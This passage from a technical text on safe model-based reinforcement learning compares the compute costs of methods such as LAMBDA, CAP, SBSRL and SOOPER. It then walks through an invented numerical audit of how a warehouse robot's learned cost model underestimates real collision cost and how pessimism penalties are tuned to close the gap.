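LAMBDA simulates 12 million steps per episode, or 120,000 for each of 100 gradient steps. With a single model, it would need 24,000 per gradient step. Each gradient step takes about half a second on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Training for a million real steps takes about 18 hours, roughly 14 of them spent on gradient steps. A real wheeled robot of the simplest type could collect that many steps in about half an hour.

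CAP's planner also needs a lot of computation. On HalfCheetah, it simulates 500 action sequences of 30 steps and refines them five times, so each decision takes 75,000 simulated steps. The penalty adds little to this because the dynamics networks already output their predicted uncertainty, and Ma and colleagues call its overhead negligible. A complete run took about 10 hours on the same type of graphics card as LAMBDA's.

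Each simulated SBSRL experiment took less than an hour and a half on an RTX 4090, a much newer card. This includes the Gaussian-process version with 30 sampled models, but only on small tasks. The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the amount of data, so doubling the data takes eight times as much computation.

Wendl and colleagues measured how many real steps SOOPER processes per second and found no significant slowdown compared with other model-based agents. Those agents used the same basic architecture, so the comparison shows that the safety check and early endings add little computing time, but not how much the ensemble adds. All these figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. A designer who needs a ranking would need to time each method on the same machine and task.

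### A worked audit

All numbers in this example are invented. A delivery robot drives through a warehouse using a camera. Each step in contact with a shelf costs 1, the discount is 0.99 and the budget is 5. No formula gives the cost from an image, so the agent has learned a cost model. Light contact does no lasting damage, so the designer can tune the penalties with real cost feedback.

The current policy has a predicted cost of 2.0. Over 200 held-out episodes, its real cost averages 6.5, with a standard error of 0.85. The measurements locate the gap:

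| Part | Direct measurement | Underestimate per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Distance to the nearest shelf wrong by 2 cm on average | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| Cost model | Catches 92% of unsafe steps | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Critic | Estimates too low even for the simulator | 0.008 | 0.8 |

The dynamics model's average error of only 2 centimetres causes about 70 percent of the gap because the robot often passes close to shelves, so pessimism belongs mainly on the dynamics. The designer compares two uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of five dynamics models. The 10 percent of steps where the models' predictions differ most in position contain 15 percent of the dynamics error, while the 10 percent where they differ most in future cost contain 70 percent. The designer therefore penalizes disagreement in future cost. At a weight of 1, this penalty adds 1.6 to the predicted cost, so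 a weight of 2 adds the 3.2 needed.

To cover the critic's error, the designer adds an upper bound over five critics, each trained in its own dynamics model. The bound adds 3.4 to the predicted cost, although the critic's error is only 0.8. The other 2.6 comes from disagreement between the dynamics models, which the penalty already covers. After the designer retrains all five critics on the same rollouts, the bound adds 0.8. A small margin on the cost model adds the remaining 0.5 and brings the predicted cost to 6.5, which equals the real cost.

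The designer now trains new policies under the penalized constraint and tests them in a detailed simulator, with five training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. The average cost is 4.6. Removing the dynamics penalty raises it to 7.1, and removing the critic bound raises it to 5.6, so the designer keeps both. Removing the cost-model margin raises it only to 4.7 and increases reward by 4 percent, so the designer drops that margin.

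The last test lowers the floor's friction by 20 percent. The real cost rises to 9.5, but the predicted cost stays near 5. The penalty hardly changes because all five dynamics models were trained on dry concrete and predict the same braking distance, which is now too short. The designer records slow driving on a polished floor and retrains the models rather than doubling the penalty, which would slow the robot everywhere. The new policy brakes earlier on the slippery floor, and its cost is 4.8 there and 4.5 on the dry floor. The designer keeps the penalty on disagreement about future cost and the small critic bound, and repeats the held-out measurements whenever the policy or the warehouse changes.
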